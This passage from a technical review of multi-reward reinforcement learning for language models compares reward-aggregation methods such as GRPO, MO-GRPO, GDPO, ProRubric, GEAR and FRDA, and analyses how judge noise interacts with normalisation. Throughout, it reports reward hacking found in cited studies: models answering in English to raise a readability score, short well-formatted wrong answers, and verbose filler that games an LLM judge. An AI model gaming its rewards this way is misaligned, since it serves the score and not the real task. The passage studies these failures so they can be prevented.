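A gate settles which reward comes first. A mismatch in scale is a simpler problem, and Ichihara and colleagues found that constants chosen before training can fix most of it. They estimated the mean and variance of each translation reward once, on the 2021 edition of their dataset, and used these throughout training in place of each group's own. Neither the model trained with this method, which they call Pre-Norm, nor the one trained with MO-GRPO exploited either reward, though MO-GRPO scored slightly higher on the 2024 test data. They interpret this to mean that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalization within each group.

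Dividing a reward by a constant before adding it is the same as giving it a weight. Pre-Norm therefore suggests that a weighted sum with sensible weights can achieve most of what MO-GRPO does, at least with two rewards. Normalization has even less to correct in a rubric of yes/no criteria, because every criterion already runs from 0 to 1 and any difference in scale comes from the weights the designer chose.

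Pre-Norm needs an extra pass over the data before training, and Ichihara and colleagues warn that learning becomes unstable when domains have different statistics. They support this with score statistics rather than a failed run. For example, their Llama model's Japanese translations averaged 0.43 for readability on news and 0.74 on social media. With a fixed mean of 0.67 and standard deviation of 0.2, an average news translation would get a normalized readability score of −1.2, so training would discourage it even if the other translations of the same text were worse.

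Subtracting the group's own mean and dividing by a fixed scale would remove this fault, but differences in spread would remain. In the same Japanese translations, the readability reward's spread was 2.4 times the accuracy reward's on social media and 3.4 times on speech. Fixed scales also go out of date as the model changes.

### A search agent whose secondary rewards depend on accuracy

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives a practitioner's version of the argument. (This is the book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, whose diluted accuracy signal came up under equal influence.) Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward had five parts:

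- F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one
- a bonus for grounding, meaning that the retrieved passages support the answer
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeated queries
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

Verma first used a weighted sum of the reward's parts. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed into very long outputs. Verma doubled the maximum length, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The agent could earn the four secondary parts without answering correctly, and they were easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. Verma argues that new weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere.

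The replacement multiplies the secondary parts by a gate that opens as the answer improves:

reward = F1 + g × (grounding − search cost − repetition − malformed calls), where g = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

Each secondary part also has its own weight. The value of g is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma prefers this to an all-or-nothing gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't matter in GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. The other reason, which is sound, is that a partly correct answer earns a little extra for being grounded, so the agent gets some guidance before it is fully right. The gate fails if F1 is close to zero on almost every rollout, because the secondary parts then hardly ever count.

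The formula gates the penalties as well as the bonus, so a wrong answer gets no extra penalty even after twenty useless searches. This is a minor waste for a search agent, but in a medical rubric the same formula would remove the penalty for a dangerous recommendation whenever the diagnosis was also wrong. Safety penalties therefore need to stay outside the gate.

Verma next tried normalizing each part of the reward within the group before combining them. The book calls this method Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization (GDPO). NVIDIA's GDPO also normalizes this way, but Verma warns that it is a different method. None of Verma's four versions beat the gated sum, and two crashed or ran out of memory. Verma attributes the failures mainly to the parts being too closely related to normalize separately.

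This is one practitioner's account of one agent, and the baseline's accuracy is uncertain because it scored 30.8% and 23.1% in two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset. The evidence for the gate is somewhat better than the evidence against normalizing separately. In a later run that added a method for keeping the agent's outputs varied, the ungated sum no longer collapsed but still did worse than the gated one.

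### Groups of criteria that must hold together

Mathematics and question answering have a single correctness reward to gate on, but a rubric may have thirty criteria and no such reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the weighted sum then lets a response miss the decision that matters and recover the points by meeting easy, less important criteria.

Before any training, the paper checks this by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

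The proposed method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, ordering tests and deciding where to send the patient. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause that voids its reward if, for example, the response delays urgent care. Ordinary GRPO then trains on the sum of the group rewards.

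Grouping criteria changes how much the expected reward rises when the model improves on each one. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. In a weighted sum, raising any criterion's pass rate by one percentage point adds about 0.33% of the group's weight to the expected reward. If the group is rewarded only when all three are met, and the model meets them independently, the same increase adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 1% = 0.81% of the group's weight for the hard criterion and 0.9 × 0.2 × 1% = 0.18% for each easy one.

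The paper trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and measured their coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each prompt, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on. The table shows the smaller model's results, averaged over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
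|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

As in the length experiment, changing the structure of the reward made a good deal of difference, while changing the weights had almost no effect. The all-or-nothing rule does not seem to be the cause, because partial credit for each group worked about as well. So did a single overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues had also found best. None of the better versions adds up separate scores for each criterion.

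Stricter rules also leave less variation to learn from. In the paper, merging every criterion into one group left about two thirds of the rollout groups tied, and a tied group produces no update. With several criterion groups, the scores are added together, so a response can still make up for failing one group by doing well on another. ProRubric's answers ran to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model, and their appropriateness stayed well below that model's.

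### Criteria that depend on one another

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, keep the criteria separate and specify how they depend on each other. Some criteria have prerequisites. For example, a response should get little credit for citing evidence if its facts are wrong. Others apply only in certain situations. A penalty for omitting a note about medical uncertainty makes sense only if the response gives clinical advice. A weighted sum ignores both kinds of dependence.

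Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to draw a graph for each rubric before training, with arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. During training, a judge gives every criterion i a score p_i between 0 and 1, and GEAR works through the graph from the conditions downward. For a criterion with one condition j, the adjusted score is

q_i = p_i × [q_j + (1 − q_j) × λ]

where λ is the share of the score that survives when the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the criterion does not apply at all without the condition. A criterion with several conditions gets one such factor for each. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total positive weight.

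If the judge scores the citation of evidence 0.9 and the facts 0.1, making the facts a strong prerequisite reduces the citation score to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25. If the facts also score 0.9, the citation score falls only to 0.83. A weighted sum would use 0.9 in both cases.

Lv and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs each, and varied only how the scores combine into a reward.

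| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same graph with all-or-nothing gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

GEAR beat the weighted sum on all three tasks with both models. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, human raters preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties. The structure of the graph matters, since GEAR did slightly worse than the plain sum on the medical benchmark when its arrows were randomly rewired. Lv and colleagues did not compare GEAR with per-criterion normalization, and the ProRubric paper has no such comparison either. Both papers show an improvement over the plain sum, but not whether settling priorities in the reward works better than normalizing each criterion.

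Strict, all-or-nothing gates did worse than no gates, which seems to contradict the mathematics results. The likely reason is that the conditions were checked less reliably. Software can check a mathematical answer almost perfectly, but a judge that reads prose makes mistakes, and under a strict gate, wrongly failing one condition removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. On hand-labelled cases, strict gates kept only 23% of the credit that responses deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR. Strict gates therefore suit conditions that software can verify, while soft gates suit those that a judge has to assess.

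GEAR depends on a good graph. Two annotators checked 180 of the graph's arrows and accepted 92% of them, but this does not show how many dependencies the graph missed. The graph also cannot represent cases where meeting either of two criteria would be enough, and it cannot supply a criterion that the designer forgot.

A simpler change achieves over half of GEAR's gain. Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the text of the criterion that depends on it, so that the judge checks both at once, and combined the criteria with the weighted sum. Averaged over the two models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

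## Does equal influence stop the model from gaming one component?

Ichihara and colleagues present per-criterion normalization as a remedy for reward hacking. It takes almost no effort to set up, whereas setting priorities in the reward requires design work for every task.

One component of a reward can dominate training in three ways. Its numbers can be larger than the others', as when one component ranges from −3 to 3 and another is 0 or 1. It can be easier, so the model masters it long before improving on harder ones. Or it can be a flawed measure that gives high scores to responses that defeat its purpose. Dividing each component by its spread directly addresses only the first problem. The model can still master an easy component first, and a flawed component still gives high scores to the same bad responses.

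Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect of size in a toy problem. A small network repeatedly chose among 50 options and received three rewards for each choice. All three rewards favoured the same options, but their random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Over 5,000 steps and five random seeds, GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. Real tasks usually mix size with the other two causes.

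### Translations that were not in Japanese

For their main experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese. They used the 2021 to 2023 data from WMT, an annual translation competition, and tested on the 2024 data. The two rewards were BLEURT, a learned score for how well a translation matches a reference, and a readability score (jReadability for Japanese, TRank for Chinese). GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with those of its untrained version, judging accuracy and readability together. They treat the trained model's win rate in these comparisons as the main result because training did not optimize it.

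An untrained model has a win rate of 50% by definition. The table reverses the sign of TRank, as in training, so higher is better in every column.

| Language and model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / MO-GRPO | Readability: untrained / GRPO / MO-GRPO | Win rate: GRPO / Dr. GRPO / MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.66 / 0.62 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.86 / 0.76 | 66.0% / 68.4% / 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 0.67 / 0.65 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.74 / 0.67 | 53.0% / 69.6% / 88.8% |
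| Japanese, Llama | 0.65 / 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.90 / 0.69 | 35.6% / 42.6% / 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 0.73 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 2.73 / 3.20 / 2.85 | 53.9% / 62.4% / 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 0.69 / 0.62 / 0.71 | 2.44 / 2.98 / 2.55 | 33.2% / 28.3% / 71.7% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all five cases. MO-GRPO never lowered accuracy, and its translations had the highest win rate every time. No humans rated the translations, which Ichihara and colleagues list as a limitation, but the gaps are large and consistent.

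The Llama model trained with GRPO lost to its untrained version in both languages because it had stopped translating. Difficult Japanese words lower the jReadability score, and English text contains none. In one example, the model answered with a simplified English paraphrase of the source sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The MO-GRPO model's Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

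Suppose seven of the eight rollouts in a group score like the Japanese translation, with a total of 1.09, and one scores like the English paraphrase, with a total of 1.56. Summed-reward GRPO gives the paraphrase an advantage of +2.65 and each translation −0.38. MO-GRPO gives the paraphrase +2.65 for readability and −2.65 for accuracy. Every rollout's combined advantage is zero, so MO-GRPO neither rewards nor penalizes the paraphrase.

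For Chinese, Ichihara and colleagues used language-detection software to count how often the Llama model's output on 851 test sentences was not in Chinese. They then fixed the readability reward by giving any non-Chinese output a very bad score, and trained again.

| Training method | Not Chinese, original reward | Not Chinese, repaired reward | Win rate, original reward | Win rate, repaired reward |
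|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Repairing the reward improved GRPO about as much as normalizing the flawed reward did, with win rates of 71.5% and 71.7%. The repair was better at removing the trick, since GRPO with the repaired reward produced non-Chinese text on 1.2% of sentences, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO with the flawed one. Combining the two remedies gave the best results, by a small margin.

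MO-GRPO worked here partly because the flawed reward also had the larger spread, 11 to 24 times that of accuracy on some of the texts. Dividing by the spread therefore cut the flawed reward's influence. If the accuracy score had been the one with the loophole, the same division would have raised its influence. Normalization works the same way whether or not a reward is flawed, so the protection depends on the flawed reward having the larger spread and on another reward that penalizes the trick.

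How much accuracy GRPO lost also depended on the model and the group size. With Sarashina, GRPO's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 as the group grew from two rollouts to six, and accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while MO-GRPO's scores barely moved. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO gained readability without losing any accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost a little accuracy under GRPO (0.59 to 0.57) and gained some under MO-GRPO (0.62).

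### Balance or no learning?

The instruction-following test on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday requests, pits quality against length and has no such loophole. The full results also include Dr. GRPO, which gave up even more length for quality than GRPO did.

| Model | Reward | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Quality | 5.55 | 5.81 | 6.24 | 5.51 |
| Qwen | Length | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
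| Llama | Quality | 5.26 | 5.56 | 5.90 | 5.28 |
| Llama | Length | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

MO-GRPO's nearly unchanged scores could mean that it balanced the components, as Ichihara and colleagues argue, or that it failed to learn. A length score of 0.42 leaves a lot of room for improvement, since an overlong answer with that score is about 2.6 times as long as the reference. A model that learned to write good answers at the right length would raise that score without losing much quality, but neither MO-GRPO run produced such answers.

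The translation results show that flat reward scores don't prove a model learned nothing. MO-GRPO left Qwen's Japanese scores almost unchanged, at 0.67 for both rewards, yet GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations 88.8% of the time. A similar comparison on AlpacaFarm would help distinguish the two readings, but Ichihara and colleagues report only the two training rewards there. When two rewards are almost exact opposites, the readings are equivalent anyway, because the normalized scores cancel and the update is close to zero.

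Training on two opposed rewards together can improve both. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trains an image generator on a checklist of whether the picture matches the prompt and on a score for which pictures people prefer. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Combining them with GDPO raised both, and it raised the checklist score more than training on the checklist alone did.

### Rubrics with uneven coverage

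Yes/no criteria all have the same range, but a rubric can contain more criteria of one kind than another. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. During ordinary training on the weighted sum, the total rubric score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated. The model ignored requirements such as conciseness and listed redundant points that happened to satisfy other criteria. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, rose and then fell.

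Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), applies per-criterion normalization to whole dimensions.

1. GPT-5.4 assigns each criterion to one dimension.
2. For each rollout, FRDA computes the share of each dimension's weight that the rollout earned.
3. It normalizes each dimension's scores within the group.
4. It averages the normalized scores over the dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers, with equal weights.
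5. It normalizes the result within the group again, which replaces GDPO's batch step.

Xia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 600 steps in each of three domains, with eight rollouts per prompt and GPT-4.1 mini as judge. They also ran Rubric Dropout, which leaves a random share of the criteria out of each reward calculation. The table shows the average test score over steps 400 to 600, when rubric hacking usually appears. For Rubric Dropout, it shows the better of two dropout rates on each benchmark.

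| Benchmark | Untrained | Weighted sum | Rubric Dropout | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.75 | 67.41 | 69.54 | 72.46 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.65 | 79.56 | 81.76 | 83.16 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.36 | 40.71 | 44.95 | 49.70 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.59 | 53.76 | 55.54 | 55.68 |

FRDA's total rubric reward rose as fast as the weighted sum's in all three domains, so slower training doesn't explain the gains. The two models earned about the same number of points, but the FRDA model earned them more evenly and did better on outside tests. FRDA helped least in medicine, where the rubrics already spread their weight most evenly over the dimensions. This is what we would expect if uneven coverage was the problem, but there are only three domains, and Xia and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs.

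FRDA slowed the hacking without stopping it. Dimensions that declined under the weighted sum also declined under FRDA, but less steeply. Average answer length on Arena-Hard grew from 3,279 to 4,496 between steps 400 and 600, compared with 3,744 to 5,180 under the weighted sum. On GPQA Diamond, FRDA fell from 55.56 at its best checkpoint to a late average of 49.70. This was a larger drop than the weighted sum's, although FRDA still scored well above it.

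Xia and colleagues also tried skipping step 3 and averaging the raw dimension scores with equal weights. The late average on Arena-Hard was 64.76, below the weighted sum's 67.41. One possible reason is that raw scores have different spreads across dimensions. Suppose one dimension has ten criteria and another has one, all with weight 1, and each rollout passes each criterion independently with probability 0.5. The share passed then has a spread of 0.16 in the large dimension and 0.50 in the small one.

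| Rule | Influence of the large dimension relative to the small one | Credit for a pass in the small dimension relative to one in the large |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.2 | 1 |
| Equal average of raw scores | 0.32 | 10 |
| FRDA | 1 | 3.2 |

FRDA's equal averaging gives the dimensions equal influence but creates the opposite imbalance, because a pass in the small dimension counts about three times as much as it does under the designer's weights.

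However, the ablation conflicts with an earlier result. Tyagi and colleagues used a category average with the same formula as this equal average as a baseline for POW3R, and it beat the plain weighted sum in all six of their comparisons. In the ablation, the two rules had almost the same best checkpoint on Arena-Hard (70.82 and 70.79), so the equal average's deficit there comes from late training. The results may conflict because of different rubrics or ordinary variation between runs, and neither paper settles the question.

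### When the easier reward wins

A reward can also dominate the others because the model learns it faster. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with three rewards for correctness, format and length. None of the rewards was flawed, and all three ran from 0 to 1 and had equal weights. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had moved to short, well-formatted wrong answers.

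This shortcut is hard to escape because GRPO learns correctness only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every problem were equally hard, 9% of groups of eight would have no correct answer at a success rate of 0.258, and 47% would have none at a success rate of 0.090. Uneven difficulty raises both percentages. Per-criterion normalization gives a rare correct answer extra credit, but it doesn't help in groups without a correct answer.

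| Qwen3-4B, average of three test sets | Correctness | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

The adaptive weights in the last row are Yuan and colleagues' own method, which raises the weight of rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or have stopped improving. They report that it also helps when combined with GDPO, which suggests that normalization leaves part of this problem unsolved. The run with fixed weights had the highest sum of the three scores, so the model followed the equal weights. However, these gave correctness less weight than the designer wanted.

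Easy rewards also gain influence when the main reward ties. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) makes an extra reward too small to reverse the ranking of two answers whose main rewards differ. But when a whole group ties on the main reward, normalization cancels the small weight, as it does for a small length weight when every answer is wrong, and the extra reward alone produces full-sized advantages. Per-criterion normalization gives the extra reward this influence in every group where it varies. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents trained with GRPO collapsed when they also received a reward based on their own predictions and the task reward hardly varied within groups. Normalizing the two rewards separately worked less well than only subtracting the mean, although only two runs tested separate normalization.

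### Where GDPO collapsed

The most serious evidence against GDPO comes from Jiang and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, DVAO. On math problems, they gave equal weight to a reward for a correct answer and a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained two Qwen3 base models, without instruction training, for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. They also tested per-criterion normalization without GDPO's batch step; this variant is the same as MO-GRPO apart from a constant factor. The figures are averages over five test sets.

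| Method | 4B: correct | 4B: within limit | 8B: correct | 8B: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25.78% | 90.41% | 33.31% | 94.28% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 39.91% | 77.84% | 52.57% | 63.47% |
| Summed-reward GRPO | 38.99% | 96.39% | 46.26% | 98.71% |
| Per-criterion, no batch step | 38.75% | 96.23% | 45.42% | 98.84% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% | 14.69% | 99.99% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% | 47.49% | 99.92% |

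Models trained with GDPO complied with the length requirement almost perfectly but lost about half the accuracy they had before training. The 8-billion-parameter model answered no problem correctly on the 2025 edition of AIME. The models also did badly on the sum of the two rewards, which makes the result worse than a trade of accuracy for brevity. The smaller model's accuracy and length-compliance percentages added up to 116 before training and 111 after. In Yuan and colleagues' run, the sum rose a great deal.

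Plain per-criterion normalization did about as well as the summed reward, so equal influence alone neither helped nor caused the collapse.

The results were different for tool calling. Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of rewards as the GDPO paper but put both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | 3B: accuracy | 3B: correct format | 7B: accuracy | 7B: correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.10% | 5.66% | 47.83% | 0.00% |
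| Summed-reward GRPO | 51.02% | 60.48% | 58.38% | 76.42% |
| Per-criterion, no batch step | 53.47% | 64.69% | 44.25% | 68.04% |
| GDPO | 52.73% | 65.88% | 60.13% | 68.12% |
| DVAO | 56.66% | 76.65% | 63.00% | 79.21% |

Here GDPO still worked, but the version without the batch step fell below the untrained 7-billion-parameter model in accuracy. With the ranges equal, GDPO also no longer beat the summed reward on format for the larger model, which fits the suspicion that part of GDPO's original gain came from correcting mismatched scales.

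DVAO had the highest accuracy of the methods trained on both rewards in all four comparisons. Since DVAO only rescales each group's summed-reward advantages, the gains must come from smaller steps on prompts where the criteria disagree, or from chance. Jiang and colleagues also varied the accuracy weight from 0.1 to 0.9 and found DVAO ahead throughout, but they report only one number per method and no spread between runs.

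### What could explain the conflict?

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that GDPO kept accuracy higher than summed-reward GRPO on most of their mathematics tests, with the same two rewards, token limit, learning rate and number of rollouts. Several differences in setup could matter.

| | GDPO paper | DVAO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Trained for reasoning or instructions | Base models |
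| Answers over the limit before training | 54% on average (7B model) | 10% (4B) and 6% (8B) |
| Prompts per batch | 512 | 128 |
| Groups with identical rewards | Filtered out | No filter mentioned |

The penalty for a violation depends on the starting model, because per-criterion normalization penalizes rare violations more heavily. The penalty for an overlong answer is 2.0 when half the answers are too long and 4.1 when one in 16 is. By comparison, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 when a quarter of the answers are right. The base models started with close to one in 16 answers too long, and they had almost nothing to gain from shorter answers. This can't be the full explanation, because the version without the batch step applied the same penalties and did not collapse.

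The only difference Jiang and colleagues describe between the two versions is the batch step. It divides every advantage by the standard deviation over the batch, and groups in which all rollouts tie make this number smaller because their advantages are zero. Suppose the two rewards are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 0.5. If half of the groups vary on both rewards and half on only one, the batch step multiplies the advantages by 1.6. If only one group in ten varies, and only on length, it multiplies them by 6.3.

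A single overlong answer in a group of 16 then has an advantage of −12.2 instead of −1.9. AdamW, the optimizer that Jiang and colleagues used, would largely cancel a constant multiplier, but this multiplier grows as groups become unanimous. The loop could reinforce itself. As correct answers become rare, most of the remaining variation comes from length, and the batch step turns that variation into full-sized updates that push the model further toward short wrong answers.

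The filter in Liu, Dong and colleagues' mathematics runs removes groups whose rewards are all the same. Every remaining group varies on at least one reward, which keeps the multiplier in this example at 2 or below unless the two rewards conflict. Tool calling would be safer even without a filter, because its graded correctness score rarely ties. This account fits the results in both papers, but nobody has tested it. A small experiment could do that by running GDPO on the base models with and without the filter. The collapse happened with both model sizes, so it is unlikely to be chance in a single run, but an error in one of the implementations would explain it as well as this account does.

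### When the measure itself is wrong

Equal influence works worst with a flawed measure that rarely gives high scores, because normalization amplifies rare high scores. Suppose four of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right. A judge also scores the reasoning in each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. It mistakenly gives 1 to one wrong answer and gives 0.5 to the other seven answers.

| Answer | Correct | Judge's score | Summed-reward GRPO | Per-criterion normalization |
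|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four right answers | 1 | 0.5 | +0.94 | +0.62 |
| Wrong answer that fools the judge | 0 | 1 | −0.13 | +1.65 |
| Three other wrong answers | 0 | 0.5 | −1.21 | −1.38 |

The summed reward mildly discourages the answer that fooled the judge. Per-criterion normalization makes it the best answer in the group.

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with such a judge's score as the only reward, and the model learned to exploit it. Accuracy reached 44.0% in the first 300 steps. The answers then grew longer because the judge scored verbose ones higher. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward climbed to its maximum of 1.0. By the end, the model was producing memorized filler unrelated to the question. This run had no other reward component to balance, so it tests the judge's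 score and not the normalization.

PAPO normalizes correctness over the whole group and the judge's score only among the correct answers, then adds the two. A wrong answer gets nothing for its reasoning, so its advantage can never be positive, which prevents the hacking. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 51.3%, compared with 46.3% for GRPO on correctness alone. Multiplying the two rewards and normalizing once also prevented the collapse but reached only 46.7%. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to groups in which every answer is right, where separate normalization still turns small differences in reasoning into a signal the model can learn from.

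*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly uses different mechanisms to control reward scale and prevent reward hacking. It normalizes its three rewards separately so that none dominates because of its scale, uses the prompt to decide which rewards apply, and adds a veto against reward hacking.

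## Does equal influence amplify noise?

Judges also make mistakes that no model has learned to exploit. A judge may pass an answer on one reading and fail it on the next, or miss a requirement in a long text. These mistakes add to a criterion's spread just as real differences between rollouts do. Per-criterion normalization divides by the whole spread, so a criterion the judge scores unreliably gets as much influence as one it scores reliably.

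### True differences and judge error

A recorded score is the score that the rollout deserves plus the judge's error. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to the deserved scores, the variances add up:

s_k² = T_k² + E_k²

Here s_k is the criterion's spread, T_k is the spread of the deserved scores and E_k is the spread of the errors. The criterion's reliability, T_k²/s_k², is the share of its variance that comes from true differences. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes the intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement between judges, as the same ratio of signal to signal plus noise. In its tests the ratio was 0.88 when judges had the full rubric and 0.63 when they graded without the official answer. Reliability also depends on the answers, because a judge that makes equally large errors everywhere is less reliable on a group of similar rollouts, where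 T_k is smaller.

Normalization gives every criterion a variance of 1 but leaves its reliability unchanged. It therefore equalizes total variance, T_k² + E_k², whereas a designer would want to equalize only the true variance, T_k². Two unrelated criteria with the same weight then contribute equally to the variance of the total reward, even if one is noisier.

| Criterion | True spread | Error spread | Reliability | Share of variance, summed reward | Share of variance, per-criterion normalization |
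|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 94% | 89% | 50% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 11% | 50% |

The judge makes equally large errors on criteria A and B. These errors account for 11% of the variance in the advantage under summed-reward GRPO and 28% under per-criterion normalization, because per-criterion normalization gives B as much influence as A.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that such errors can flip the sign of an advantage when they are about as large as a response's true distance from the group mean. If the errors are normally distributed and the group is large, a response whose true score is one true spread above the mean also has a recorded score above the mean with probability Φ(T_k/E_k), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is almost certain for A and has a probability of 84% for B. Normalization changes neither probability,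 but it gives B, the less dependable criterion, more influence on the total.

### One wrong pass

If a fraction p of the group passes a pass/fail criterion, each passing rollout has a normalized score of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), or √((1 − p)/p). If only one rollout of G passes, p is 1/G and the score is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight. The credit per pass in that case is 3.02, as worked out earlier, which is 1.5 times the credit of 2.00 when half the group passes.

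Suppose all eight rollouts in a group should fail a criterion, and the judge wrongly passes 2% of failing responses. The chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. In those groups the criterion gets a full share of influence, all of it due to judge error. In the other 85%, it correctly has no influence.

Larger groups make this worse. The last two columns of the table show how much variance the false passes add, on average over many groups, compared with a criterion of the same weight that half the group passes.

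| Group size | Chance of a false pass | Score of a lone pass | Credit relative to an evenly split criterion | Added variance, plain sum | Added variance, per-criterion normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 2.65 | 1.5 | 8% | 15% |
| 16 | 28% | 3.87 | 2.1 | 8% | 28% |
| 64 | 73% | 7.94 | 4.0 | 8% | 73% |

In the plain sum, the false passes have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 at any group size, which is 8% of the 0.25 for an evenly split criterion. After normalization, the variance is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 otherwise, so its average equals the chance that a group contains a false pass. Equal influence therefore increases the noise from this criterion, relative to an evenly split one, roughly twofold in groups of eight and ninefold in groups of 64.

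If the false pass is the only difference in the group, summed-reward GRPO also gives it an advantage of +2.65. When several criteria truly vary, σ is larger and the false pass adds less to the advantage.

Normalizing each criterion separately gives extra credit for rare passes, which is one of its attractions, but rare passes are also the most likely to be wrong. The next table assumes that the judge fails 2% of the responses that deserve to pass and passes 2% of those that deserve to fail. Because errors in yes/no verdicts depend on the deserved verdict, reliability here means the squared correlation between the deserved and recorded verdicts.

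| Share of rollouts that deserve to pass | Share of recorded passes that are wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 92% |
| 10% | 16% | 81% |
| 1% | 67% | 32% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

The same figures apply in reverse to a rule that nearly every rollout follows. A lone failure gets −2.65, and if only 1% of rollouts truly break the rule, two thirds of the recorded violations are false.

### How often judges err

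An error rate of 2% is optimistic for criteria that vary. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* had a judge score the same responses three times on three medical and scientific datasets. Two verdicts on the same response and criterion agreed 94.9% of the time overall, but only 88.9% of the time on criteria that between 10% and 90% of 48 rollouts passed. If each verdict departs from the judge's usual one at a constant rate, that rate is 2.6% overall and 5.9% on these criteria. These rates measure only inconsistency, so they exclude mistakes the judge makes all three times.

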